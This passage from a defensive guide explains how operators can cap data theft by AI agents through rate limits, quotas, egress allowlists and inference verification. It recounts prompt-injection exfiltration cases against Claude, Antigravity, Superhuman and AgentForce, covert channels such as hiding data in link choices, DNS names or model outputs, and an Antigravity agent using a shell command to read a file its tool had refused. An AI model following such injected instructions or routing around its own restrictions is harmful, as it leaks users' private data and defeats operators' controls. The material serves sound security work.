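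If an agent does have to hold a credential, the operator can rotate it, replacing it at regular intervals. Rotation works best together with a tight limit. The fetch tool with 26 links, limited to ten fetches a day, can leak 47 bits a day, so a thief could have a whole 256-bit key on the sixth day. If the operator changes the key every night, the thief gets at most 47 bits of each key before it stops working.

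With 220 free characters, one fetch is enough to leak the key, so rotation cannot prevent the leak. It only shortens how long the stolen key works, and an hour is enough to copy 20 MB. Passwords that people choose are also easier to steal than random keys. If a password has 60 bits of unpredictability, leaking 47 of them leaves 13, or about 8,000 guesses, which a computer can try before the nightly change.

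An operator can apply the same idea to customer data only as far as the agent's job allows. The agent has to read the parcel's status to answer the question, but it may not need the customer's email address. An email tool could accept a customer number and look up the address itself.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Model weights are at the other end of the scale. They are the billions of numbers that training a model produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security measures. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights.

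The controls rely on the weights being large. Copying them out under a low limit takes a long time, and an unusually large transfer stands out, so security systems can block it. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder would find it very hard to get the weights out before being caught, even after breaking into much of the company's other infrastructure. It also sees the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case it later has to move the weights there.

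Anthropic reports that before its staff could restrict outgoing data, they had to find out what was leaving the company's systems and how, and that this work improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks, apart from any effect of the limit itself. An operator of a support agent would probably benefit in the same way, since setting a sensible cap on the email tool requires knowing how much the agent normally sends.

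In its announcement, Anthropic singles out these controls as more specific to protecting weights than measures such as requiring two people to approve access, which other security-conscious organisations already used. But it calls the controls preliminary, and neither document gives a limit in bytes or any test results. The protections as a whole are also not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. The documents are good evidence that a leading developer thought such controls were worth building, but don't show how well the controls work.

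### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A bandwidth limit cannot go below the traffic customers need. If a company sends out 1 TB of answers a day, an intruder who hides the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography, can steal a 1 TB model in about a day without increasing traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to slow such a theft. They assume the intruder controls the server that runs the model and can change every answer before it leaves.

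Their method relies on the fact that a model's randomness is repeatable. For each token of an answer, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. The draw depends on a starting number called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, a second run should therefore produce the same answer. The system works in three steps:

1. A server between the model and its users records every question, answer and seed.
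2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the records and checks them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ from the expected ones by more than honest variation can explain.

Some variation always remains even without tampering, because computers round off fractions and the order in which they add numbers changes with the load on the machine. In the experiments, this could change about 2% of tokens. For each token, the verifier estimates how likely rounding alone was to produce it, and accepts the token if that likelihood is above a threshold.

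An intruder who wants to avoid detection can choose only tokens that the verifier would accept. If it would accept A tokens at some position, that position carries at most log₂ A bits, as a choice among A links would. If it would accept only one, the intruder can send nothing at that position. If it accepted two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the intruder could send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits for a free choice from the model's vocabulary.

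The likelihood estimates are imperfect, and in one experiment about 0.1% of honestly drawn tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which the verifier treats a badly scoring token as suspicious rather than dangerous if it is still among the model's most likely choices. With a cut-off at the eight most likely tokens, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

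Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the model has to write one token at a time, while the verifier already has the full text and can process all positions in one pass. The verifier also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. In practice the security team would want a much larger sample, because a single odd answer proves little.

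Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, they calculated that an undetected intruder could use less than 0.5% of the channel. This would slow theft by a factor of at least 200, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. They argue that a stolen model may have lost its value by then. Customer records stay useful for longer, since most people still live at the same address after 200 days.

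### How far the slowdown can be trusted

The 0.5% is an upper limit calculated from the tokens the verifier would accept, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thefts to be slower. However, they measured it on ordinary prompts. The intruder's accomplice can pose as a customer and choose the questions, and might find some for which the verifier would accept more tokens. The paper leaves open how much this would speed up the theft.

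The slowdown also depends on what checks the company already had. With no checks, an intruder could fill the answers with gibberish that carries 16 bits per token. Many companies could already catch that with a simple filter for improbable text, which would force the intruder to write natural-looking answers with far fewer hidden bits. For a company with such a filter, the slowdown is probably well below 200 times.

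The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The rate is per token, so a 500-token answer would produce up to five false alarms at the higher rate, while the lower rate would produce one in every 20 such answers. A security team could perhaps work with the lower rate, but at the higher rate it would have to combine scores over many answers before reacting to anything.

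The method also depends on strong assumptions. The verification server must be honest, the records complete and safe from tampering, and the samples chosen unpredictably. The intruder must not be able to choose the seeds, since that choice could carry a message. There must also be no side channels, such as the timing of the answers, an assumption that excludes the kind of leak Lampson demonstrated with the speed of a computer.

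This method would not catch a hijacked support agent. It detects answers that the model would not have produced, but an agent under prompt injection leaks data while running normally. A verifier that repeated the run with the same ticket and seed would get the same email, containing the same stolen records, and accept it.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder might copy the weights from a backup service, where they would probably be encrypted, and then need to smuggle out only the small decryption key. If the 0.5% refers to the 16 bits that a freely chosen token can carry, 0.08 bits per token remain, and a 256-bit key takes 3,200 tokens, or seven answers of ordinary length.

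## Limiting how often and how much each tool may be used

An agent that can make enough tool calls can leak any amount of data, even if each call carries very little. A rate limit caps how much a tool may be used per unit of time, and a quota caps total use over a task, a day or another fixed scope. Either one sets a known maximum on how much data can be stolen, as long as the operator counts the right things and includes every call.

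### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

The simplest rate limiter divides time into fixed windows and counts the calls in each. PolicyLayer, which sells policy software for agents, lets an operator set a limit such as five calls an hour and resets its counter to zero at the top of each hour. An agent can make up to twice the limit in a short time if its calls fall on both sides of a reset. If the limit is 60 fetches an hour, the agent can make 60 at 9:59 and another 60 at 10:00, and the limiter allows all 120 because they fall in two different windows.

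A sliding window has no such edge, because it always looks back over the same length of time. Microsoft's draft gateway specification requires this method:

1. The limiter keeps a list of the times of the agent's recent calls.
2. When a new call arrives, it deletes every time older than the window.
3. If the list is shorter than the limit, it adds the new call and lets it through. Otherwise it refuses the call.

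The agent can then make no more than 60 fetches in any one-hour period. Microsoft prefers this method to a token bucket because it works "without burst spikes". That is only partly true, since an agent that has been idle for an hour can still make all 60 fetches in one second.

A token bucket limits bursts and the steady rate of calls separately. The bucket holds up to B tokens, which are units of permission, not the text tokens a model reads. It starts full and refills at r tokens a minute. Each call uses one token, and the limiter refuses calls while the bucket is empty. Microsoft's *Chapter 3*, from a tutorial on policies for agents, gives the example of a bucket that holds three tokens and gains one a second. If an agent makes five requests at once, three pass and two fail, and a second later there is room for one more.

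At most B + rT calls can pass in any period of length T. The bucket contains at most B tokens at the start of the period and gains at most rT during it. Every call uses one token, and the bucket cannot go below zero. An agent reaches this maximum by using B tokens at once from a full bucket and then making a call whenever a new token arrives. Waiting after the bucket is full does not allow more calls, because a full bucket discards new tokens.

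Suppose the support agent's fetch tool has a bucket of ten tokens that gains one a minute. In eight hours, or 480 minutes, it allows at most 10 + 480 = 490 fetches. At 165 bytes each, they carry about 81 kB, or roughly 400 of the 100,000 customer records. At that rate, stealing the whole table would take 84 days, compared with 34 hours at 60 fetches a minute.

The three methods differ greatly over two minutes but very little over a working day:

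| Method | Setting | Most fetches in two minutes | Most fetches in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 60 in each clock hour | 120 | 540 |
| Sliding window | 60 in any hour | 60 | 480 |
| Token bucket | 10 at once, then 1 a minute | 12 | 490 |

An operator worried about bulk theft should therefore focus more on the rate than on the algorithm. A low burst limit mainly gives the security team more time to react.

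A rate limit high enough for busy moments usually allows too many calls over a whole day. One token a minute allows 1,440 fetches a day, while the support agent's 50 tickets might need only 50 fetches. Microsoft suggests combining a token bucket with a hard cap on the total number of calls. Adding a quota of 100 fetches a day to the bucket would reduce the most data that can leave in a day to 16.5 kB, or about 80 records.

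In Microsoft's tutorial, the operator writes the hard cap on tool calls in a policy file under the name max_tool_calls, but the software that evaluates the policy does not enforce it. The application has to read the number, count the calls and stop the agent, so filling in the file alone does not limit the agent's calls.

### What to count

A count of calls, which is what Microsoft's gateway keeps, treats a short fetch and a 1 MB email alike. It is better to count the thing that a thief would take:

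- **Bytes**, for tools that accept free text or files. A token bucket can count bytes if each call uses as many tokens as it has bytes. The rate limiter in Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* lets the operator set a cost for each request, which would make this possible. A bucket of 10,000 bytes that gains 100 a minute allows at most 58,000 bytes in eight hours, or 290 records. It also refuses any single email over 10,000 bytes, because it never holds enough tokens for one.
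- **Rows**, for database tools. One query can return one customer or all 100,000. Microsoft's *Supplemental*, a guide to policies for MCP, limits a database tool to ten queries a minute and refuses queries that contain commands for deleting or altering data. A query that reads the entire customer table contains no such command and counts as one of the ten.
- **Distinct recipients**, for messages. A normal reply has one. An agent that has written to 300 addresses in an hour is sending out a mailing, even if every message is short.
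- **New destinations**, meaning servers or addresses that the agent has never contacted before. The support desk looks up parcels on the same few courier sites every day, so a quota of one new site a day would hardly affect its work.

Failed calls should count towards the limit too. If an agent fetches a page that does not exist, the server still receives the address and any data in it. Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude counts failed fetches. The fetch tool of orq.ai, another gateway provider, checks each address before sending the request, and according to *web fetch*, an address that fails this check does not use up any of the quota. A rejected request leaks no data because it is never sent. But the model also receives the reason for the rejection, so a hijacked agent can try many addresses without using up its quota until it learns which ones the rules allow.

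A limit on model tokens, which many companies already use to control spending, is no substitute for a limit on tool calls. Lin (2026), in *Secure MCP Tool Calls with Guardrails and Rate Limits*, explains that in AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, tool calls use no model tokens and so never count towards a token limit. However, if an application has used up its token allowance on requests to the model, AISIX also rejects its tool calls until the allowance renews.

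### Whom to count it against

A limiter needs a separate count, with its own allowance, for each tool, session, user, agent or destination. Counting by the wrong one can make a strict limit almost useless.

| Counted against | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One conversation that gets out of hand | Parallel and new sessions |
| User | Everything done under one account | A thief with several accounts |
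| Agent | All the sessions of one agent | Other agents with the same access |
| Tool | One way out | Other ways out |
| Destination | Repeated sending to one address | Sending a little to many addresses |

Rivano, which makes an MCP gateway, gives every session its own rate-limit bucket. Rivano's *Rate-limit a tool* acknowledges that total throughput is the rate multiplied by the number of active sessions. Ten parallel sessions of the support agent, each allowed 490 fetches in eight hours, could make 4,900 fetches in that time and leak about 4,000 records. Three such agents, each running ten sessions, could leak about 12,000.

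Many short sessions can be even worse, because every new bucket starts full. Across n sessions that run for a combined time S, an agent can make nB + rS calls. If the harness opens a new session for each ticket and each session starts with ten tokens, an attacker who sends 1,000 tickets gets 10,000 fetches without waiting for a refill. A per-session limit helps when a conversation gets stuck in a loop, but anyone who can write to the support desk can start more sessions.

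Separate limits for several tools also add up. The fetch tool's 490 calls carry 81 kB, and an email tool limited to 50 messages of 2,000 bytes can carry another 100 kB. When a hijacked agent reaches one tool's limit, it can continue with the other.

The remedy is a shared budget, a single count that all sessions, agents and tools draw on. Microsoft's tutorial describes a limiter with one bucket for each agent and a global bucket for all of them, and a call passes only if both contain a token. If the global bucket holds B tokens and gains r a minute, all the agents together can make at most B + rT calls in T minutes, however many sessions they open. AISIX does the same for an application and the servers it calls. In Lin's example, an agent may make 120 calls a minute in total but only ten to the payments server, and each payments call counts against both limits. For the support agent, the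 shared budget should be in bytes, since one 2,000-byte email carries as much as 12 fetches.

A shared budget creates a new risk, because one hijacked session can use it up and leave the others unable to answer customers. An attacker might do this on purpose. Keeping a smaller limit on each session as well reduces this risk. If ten sessions share 490 fetches a day and none may use more than 100, one hijacked session can take only about a fifth of the budget.

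All copies of a gateway also have to share one count. If a company runs four copies and each keeps its own count in memory, the real limit is four times the intended one. Microsoft's specification lets the copies keep a shared count in an external store. It also requires the gateway to ignore capitalization and stray spaces in an agent's name, so that "Support-Agent" and "support-agent" don't get separate limits.

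Who supplies that name matters even more. One component in Microsoft's tutorial reads the agent's identity from a header in the web request. If the agent can write its own headers and nothing else verifies them, it can invent a new name for every call and get a full bucket each time. The gateway should identify the agent by a credential the agent cannot change or replace.

### Quotas on reading

Limits on reading protect against every sink, including those the operator has overlooked, because an agent cannot leak a record it hasn't read. If the support agent handles 50 tickets a day and may read five records for each, it can leak at most 250 records a day, even through an email tool that accepts 1 MB. If the operator limits both reading and sending, the tighter limit caps the loss, and the other still helps if the first was set wrongly.

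The agent needs a daily limit as well as a quota per ticket. With a quota of five records per ticket, an attacker who sends 1,000 tickets would get access to 5,000 records. The quota also has to apply wherever data leaves the database. If the email tool can attach a database export by itself, the agent can send records that it never looked up, and a count in the lookup tool will not include them.

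The example in Microsoft's guide to MCP policies allows 30 file reads and ten database queries a minute, within a global cap of 60 calls a minute. Even if every query returned only one record, the agent could read 4,800 records in eight hours, so the policy also needs a daily quota.

Cloudflare, the network and security company, took a different approach when it wanted its internal agents to do more than read. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, describe the resulting system, which is now in private beta for customers. It assigns each tool to one of four risk tiers, based on how much the tool's calls can change: read only, minimal impact, contained write or critical. Read-only calls pass through unchanged. Copying a customer list changes nothing, so the support agent's lookup and fetch tools would presumably both count as read only, although together they are enough to steal customer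 data. The example configuration places an email tool in the contained-write tier, where WriteGuard adds a label identifying the agent, records the call and lets it through.

### What existing limits are for

WriteGuard is meant to stop agents that make too many changes or go beyond their task. Roe-Meschke and Johnson illustrate the problem with an imaginary engineer called Joe, whose agent closes thousands of tickets between noon and 4 p.m. Joe has several agents running in three sessions, all under his account, and his colleagues need half an hour to find the one responsible. With WriteGuard, they could see which session made each change and switch off the tool that closes tickets. Cloudflare has already switched off the tool that merges code, because merging usually triggers a release.

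The WriteGuard article does not describe any rate limit or quota. A limit of 100 closed tickets an hour would have kept Joe's agent to about 400 by 4 p.m., but a limit on Joe's account would also have counted the tickets he was closing by hand. To count the agent's closures separately from Joe's, a limiter would need a record of who made each change, which WriteGuard keeps.

Microsoft's tutorial gives three reasons for rate limits: agents in a loop can use up API quotas, run up costs and overload other services. Microsoft's guide to MCP policies adds another reason, which is that agents can stray from their task. These reasons explain why the default limits are so high. The table shows how long it would take to extract the customer table in fetches of 165 bytes.

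| Limit | Time to leak 20 MB |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's default for standard agents, 20 calls a second | 1.7 hours |
| Microsoft's default for untrusted agents, 5 calls a second | 6.7 hours |
| Microsoft's gateway default, 100 calls in 5 minutes | 4 days |
| Bucket of 10, then 1 call a minute | 84 days |
| Quota of 100 calls a day | More than 3 years |

An operator who kept the defaults could lose the whole table in one working day, even through an agent that Microsoft's software classed as untrusted. The defaults are reasonable for protecting a server, but Microsoft could not have known how much data each operator's tools would expose.

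Anthropic has suggested that developers worried about data theft cap the number of fetches, using a setting called max_uses. According to Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a Chinese edition of the web fetch documentation that covers the tool's current version (web_fetch_20260318), the setting limits fetches in one turn, which is the model's work on one user message and can span several requests to Anthropic's servers. There is no default, so a developer who does not choose a number has no cap. Anthropic's web search tool has the same setting, and its documentation gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

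A cap per turn resets whenever the user writes again. With max_uses set to five, an attacker who sends 50 messages could get up to 250 fetches. If a turn spans several requests, the count also leaves out fetches that Claude ran in earlier requests from inside a program it wrote. Anthropic's Managed Agents enable the fetch tool by default and do not offer max_uses.

Anthropic's fetch tool has no daily quota, and a gateway on the operator's side can't easily add one, because Anthropic's servers carry out each fetch while producing the answer and the operator learns of it only afterwards. However, Anthropic reports the number of fetches with every response, so the operator's software can add them up and leave the fetch tool out of further requests once the day's total reaches a set quota. The last response before the cutoff may exceed the quota slightly.

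Microsoft's documents offer little evidence on how much data such limits protect in practice. The gateway specification reports no test of leakage. Microsoft ran a benchmark with 45 attack prompts and 15 legitimate ones, and found a policy violation rate of about 27% when only written instructions restrained the agent. The result supports using a gateway, but the benchmark did not compare leaks with and without a quota.

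The B + rT limit holds for any gateway that counts every call, so it needs no experiment. A test would still be useful for finding calls the gateway doesn't count, such as Claude's fetches from inside a program, and for measuring how much legitimate work the quota interrupts. This would require running the same hijacked and legitimate tasks with and without the quota, then comparing the number of records stolen and tasks refused.

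### Setting the number

A limit meant to prevent data theft should be just above what the agent normally needs, which the operator can find in the logs. If the limit is only there to protect a server, it can be just below the load that would overwhelm the server.

Suppose the support agent handled 1,000 tickets last month. Of these, 940 needed one customer record, 50 needed two, nine needed between three and five, and one needed 40. A limit of five records per ticket would have interrupted only one ticket. A limit of 40 would have interrupted none, but every hijacked ticket could expose eight times as many records. It is better to set the limit at five and have a person handle the one unusual ticket.

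An operator can set the other limits in the same way:

1. Run the limiter for several weeks in a mode that records what it would have refused but lets everything through. Lin recommends this for rules about the content of calls, and it suits limits just as well.
2. Count the use of each tool per ticket, per hour and per day, in bytes, records or recipients as well as calls. Look at the peaks, because an average hides them.
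3. Base the burst on the busiest few minutes, the refill rate on the busiest hour and the quota on the busiest day, with a small margin for each.
4. Work out the largest loss these numbers allow and decide whether the company could accept it.

If the busiest day had 85 fetches, a quota of 100 leaves some room and limits the day's loss to about 80 records. That loss may be tolerable for parcel deliveries but probably isn't for medical records. A lower quota would interrupt normal work, so to reduce the loss further, the operator would have to restrict what each fetch can carry or which records the agent can read.

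Past use is an imperfect guide to setting limits. If a tool was already leaking data during the weeks logged, the limit will be high enough for the leak to continue, so someone should look through the largest and strangest calls before treating the log as normal. Use also changes with the seasons, and a quota based on March will be too low for December, when there are more parcels. The operator could instead allow, say, two fetches per ticket, so that the total allowed grows with the workload. But attackers can send tickets too, so the total still needs a fixed ceiling.

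The limiter in Microsoft's tutorial warns the calling program once it has used 80% of its capacity, so that the program can slow down. This helps a legitimate program avoid errors, but a hijacked agent could use the warning to stay just below the limit. An operator concerned about theft should send the warning to the security team instead. Thefts that stay well below the limit are visible only in the logs.

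### Bulk work and refused calls

Sometimes a legitimate task needs far more than the limit allows. If a courier goes out of business, the company may have to email 3,000 customers, which would take 60 days at 50 emails a day. Raising the agent's limit to 3,000 for one day would also raise it for anyone who hijacks a ticket that day.

A separate job with its own quota is safer. It can send a fixed text to a list of addresses from the database, without reading any tickets or web pages. Outsiders then cannot inject instructions into it, so the high limit is much less risky.

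If the task does need the agent, the operator can use step-up approval, in which a person approves a higher limit for one job. The request should specify the recipients, the number of messages and when the permission ends. People are more likely to think carefully about one request to send 3,000 emails than about 3,000 separate requests.

Microsoft's gateway asks for approval before it checks the call budget, so a person can approve a call that the gateway then refuses. The specification lets an operator reset the agent's budget, but the agent can then use it for any calls, including ones unrelated to the approved job.

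Checking the budget last also means the rate limit does not limit the number of approval requests. A hijacked agent could keep asking until a tired employee says yes. An operator who relies on approvals should limit those requests as well.

When the gateway refuses a call, it needs to give the agent the reason. PolicyLayer returns a message naming the limit the agent has reached, such as five new issues per hour, so that the agent can wait, tell the user or do something else. Other systems use error codes. Microsoft's service limiter returns the standard web error for too many requests and the number of seconds to wait. Lin's gateway returns the same error without contacting the tool and records the refused attempt. Claude receives an error when it exceeds max_uses and then continues its turn.

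A clear error message tells a hijacked agent when to try again, but this hardly helps the thief, because the B + rT limit already assumes perfect timing. A vague message can do more harm, because an agent that has not been hijacked may repeat a failed call in a loop or look for a workaround if it isn't told why the call failed. If it cannot email a customer, it might post the same details through another tool. A budget shared across tools limits how much data can leave this way, and the message can tell the agent to pass the ticket to a person.

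A quota can also stop a job partway through. If the quota runs out after 50 of 3,000 emails, someone has to find out which customers have received the news. The gateway could avoid this by checking the total before the first email goes out, but it would need the total in advance. Microsoft is exploring a feature, not yet available, in which agents declare what they plan to do so that the gateway can check the whole plan.

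If the operator has set the limits well, legitimate work will rarely reach them, so an agent that repeatedly exceeds them is suspicious. In Microsoft's tutorial, repeated rate-limit violations are one of six listed reasons for using the kill switch. The switch stops the agent immediately and reverses the unfinished steps of its work, but it cannot recall an email that has already arrived.

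## Restricting where a call can go

A quota of 100 fetches a day still lets a thief take about 80 customer records, but the support agent never needs to contact a thief's server. The operator can list the few destinations the agent needs and block everything else. But many people can receive data through the same website, so permitting a site often permits recipients the operator never considered.

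A block on destinations works even when the malicious instructions come from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter for injected instructions had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on the agent's environment would have helped, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

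### Default-deny egress

Under default-deny egress, the agent's environment has no connection to the outside except the ones the operator has opened. Usually the only one leads to a proxy outside the agent's sandbox, which can check destinations as well as add credentials. A fetch of the courier's tracking page then works like this:

1. The fetch tool asks the proxy for a connection to the courier's site.
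2. The proxy compares the site's name with the allowlist and refuses the connection if the name is missing.
3. The proxy looks up the site's network address and checks that it does not belong to a machine inside the company.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes the data along. If the courier's site redirects the tool to another site, the tool has to ask again, and the proxy repeats the checks.

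Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the name of the site but not the rest of the address or the content. To check those, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which works only if the programs in the sandbox accept a security certificate that the proxy issues.

DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, needs its own rule. To translate a name, a DNS resolver usually queries a server that the domain's owner controls. If a hijacked agent looks up a name that contains a customer's details and ends in a thief's domain, the thief's server receives those details, even if the proxy would block the web request that normally follows. A name can have up to 253 characters, so one lookup can carry almost as much as one fetch.

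NVIDIA recommends restricting DNS lookups to resolvers the operator trusts. This stops the agent from contacting a thief's resolver directly, but a trusted resolver that accepts queries for any name will still pass the query on to the thief's server, so the resolver must also reject names that are not on the allowlist. Alternatively, the operator can block DNS in the sandbox and leave lookups to the proxy, which checks the name first.

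Somebody also has to decide what happens when the agent needs an unlisted site. NVIDIA suggests asking the user to approve each connection separately, and adding a company-wide list of forbidden sites that users cannot override. Asking users suits a programmer at a keyboard better than a support desk that runs at night. Even programmers approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, requests fell by 84%, which gives users fewer chances to approve something out of habit. An agent that works unattended should refuse unlisted sites and pass the ticket to a person.

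### Where to enforce the list

The operator can enforce an allowlist in the operating system, the proxy or the tool itself. Each has access to different information about a call.

| Place | What it can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Which program connects to which network address | Data for another site at the same address |
| Proxy | The site's name and, after decryption, the whole request | Connections that do not go through the proxy |
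| Tool | The task, the customer and the arguments | Requests from other tools and programs |

An allowlist inside the fetch tool is the easiest kind to write, but also the easiest to bypass. By default, the file tools in Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open files that a project excludes from version control, which often contain passwords. Willison describes a test in which the agent was refused such a file, reasoned that the restriction would not apply to a shell command, and used one to read the file. An agent can bypass a fetch tool's allowlist in the same way if it can run a program that makes its own web requests.

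Operating system rules cover such programs too, but they work mainly with network addresses, and a large hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address. The usual solution is for the operating system to block all connections except those to the proxy, which checks the site names. The tool can then add rules that depend on the task, such as which customer may receive a reply.

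Microsoft is testing a policy that limits where an agent can connect. The policy is set outside the agent's code, in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running AI applications. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a policy for an agent that checks invoices and needs only a finance service and a vendor service. The policy lists both by exact name, because a reviewer can understand exact names more easily than a wildcard that covers a family of sites. In Audit mode, the operator observes which destinations the agent contacts. In Enforced mode, Foundry blocks connections to every destination the policy does not permit, except for connections Foundry itself needs.

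The sample policy is easy to misread because it contains the settings "Blocking" and "Deny" while the network mode is still Audit. An operator who used the file unchanged could observe a leak but would not block it. Imam recommends testing one permitted call and one call that the policy should refuse. A successful call to the finance service proves only that the agent works. Microsoft released the feature as a preview in September 2026 and does not intend it for production use.

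A sandbox can also fail to start. The software company GitLab uses agents for programming jobs it calls flows. By default, a sandboxed flow can contact only the local machine, the customer's GitLab site and GitLab's agent service. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, these restrictions depend on a separate program, Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. If that program is missing or lacks the system privileges it needs, the flow runs anyway, with a warning in the job log. The administrator's allowlist then has no effect, and the agent can contact anything its machine can reach.

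Administrators can choose a stricter setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox is unavailable. This setting does not guarantee isolation, because GitLab checks only that a command with the right name exists, and a project that supplies its own software image controls what that command does. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine that runs them. Imam's test would also help. If the harness tried to reach a forbidden site at the start of every job and stopped the job if the connection succeeded, it would detect a missing sandbox before the agent had read anything.

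GitLab's lenient default avoids outages that strict sandboxes cause. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records that on 3 June a configuration change left new projects unable to start agent jobs, because the sandbox's proxy did not support WebSocket, a type of long-lived connection. Operators who insist on the sandbox can expect such failures occasionally. But if an agent has access to 100,000 customer records, a few hours of unanswered tickets usually do less harm than a data theft.

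### A permitted domain is not a permitted recipient

An allowlist names sites, but the operator wants to control who receives the data. GitLab offers a list of more than 100 domains that programmers commonly need, including GitHub and the storage services of Amazon and Google. Anyone can open an account with these services and receive files there. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that data could leave through those domains. Researchers have found the same gap in several products whose allowlists looked much tighter.

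In October 2025, Claude's chat application could run code in a sandbox whose default network setting, "Package managers only", permitted a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's own API, which saves each uploaded file to the account whose key accompanies the request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* shows that injected instructions could supply a thief's key and make Claude upload the user's data to the thief's account. Each file could be up to 30 MB, so one upload could have carried the support desk's whole customer table.

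Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog, proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then confirmed five days later that it should not have done so. The fault was still there in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Two days later, PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrated the same theft with confidential property documents. The company hid the instructions in a document that the user uploaded, and the agent never asked for approval.

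Anthropic's eventual fix closely resembles Rehberger's proposal. A second proxy decrypts Cowork's traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to the virtual machine they come from, so it refuses requests with anyone else's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something, since those fetches would bypass the sandbox's proxy.

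Anthropic says this proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's request. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the proxy. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the domain offers. By that standard, the old entry permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

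The gap in Antigravity was easier to spot. Its browser could visit only sites on an allowlist, but in November 2025 PromptArmor found that the default list included a site for testing web requests. Anyone can create an address there and read whatever is sent to it, so an attacker could use it to collect stolen data. An operator can close this gap by removing the site from the list. Willison reports that Google already listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix. His fallback is to give coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft costs less.

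Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, relied on the browser to enforce a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load images and other material. Its policy permitted images from the domain that hosts Google Docs, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can record data contained in the address of an ordinary page request. An email containing injected instructions could therefore make the assistant display an image whose address pointed to an attacker's form and contained the contents of dozens of other emails. The browser would submit those contents to the form when it tried to load the image. Superhuman treated the report of the flaw as urgent and issued a fix in January 2026.

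The Superhuman leak also shows the limits of a rule that permits reading but not sending. One example policy for Cloudflare's proxy refuses every request except GET, the type browsers use to load pages. This would stop an ordinary file upload, but the Google form accepted the data through a GET request.

ForcedLeak, the leak of sales leads from Salesforce's AgentForce in September 2025, depended on an image from a domain that Salesforce's content security policy still trusted. Salesforce had let the domain's registration expire, and the Noma Security researchers who discovered and named the leak registered the domain themselves. According to Willison, Salesforce then corrected the policy and introduced a list of trusted URLs, which prevents the agent from producing links to other domains. An operator can avoid the same mistake by giving every allowlist entry an owner and an expiry date, and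 by removing a domain from the allowlist before giving it up.

If an allowlisted service is compromised, the agent can reach the internet through that service's own connection. InfoQ (2026) therefore counts approved services as part of what an operator has to defend.

### Checking where an address came from

An allowlist of sites does not suit an agent that researches the open web, because nobody can predict which sites it will need. Some developers instead check where the exact address came from. An address that existed before the agent read any private data cannot contain that data.

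Claude's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. If injected instructions make Claude add a customer's name to the end of an address, the tool will not open the altered address.

The rule would also block the support agent's fetch in the parcel task if the agent built the tracking address from the parcel number. The operator can avoid this by having the lookup tool return the complete address, because Claude's fetch tool accepts addresses from the developer's own tools. The fetch tool also accepts any address in a user message, and Willison pointed out in September 2025 that many applications paste outside text into those messages. A support desk does this with every ticket, so a thief could include a selection of links in the ticket.

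In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that an agent could leak data through its choice of links. He tested the Claude chat application, which keeps memories of a user's earlier conversations. Its fetch tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where he claimed to need the visitor's name and provided a separate link for each letter. Claude spelled out the name by following these links in order, and each choice conveyed 4.7 bits. Paul's site had supplied every address that Claude visited.

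In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these pages only to Claude, so anyone checking it in a browser would have found nothing suspicious. Anthropic said it had already identified the fault internally, and it did not pay Paul a reward. It then removed the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched.

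The drawback of this fix is that an agent can no longer go from a courier's home page to its notice about delays unless the notice also appears in search results. A thief could perhaps still offer the agent a choice of pages through the search engine, but getting many pages indexed and making the right ones appear together would be much harder than generating links on the thief's own site.

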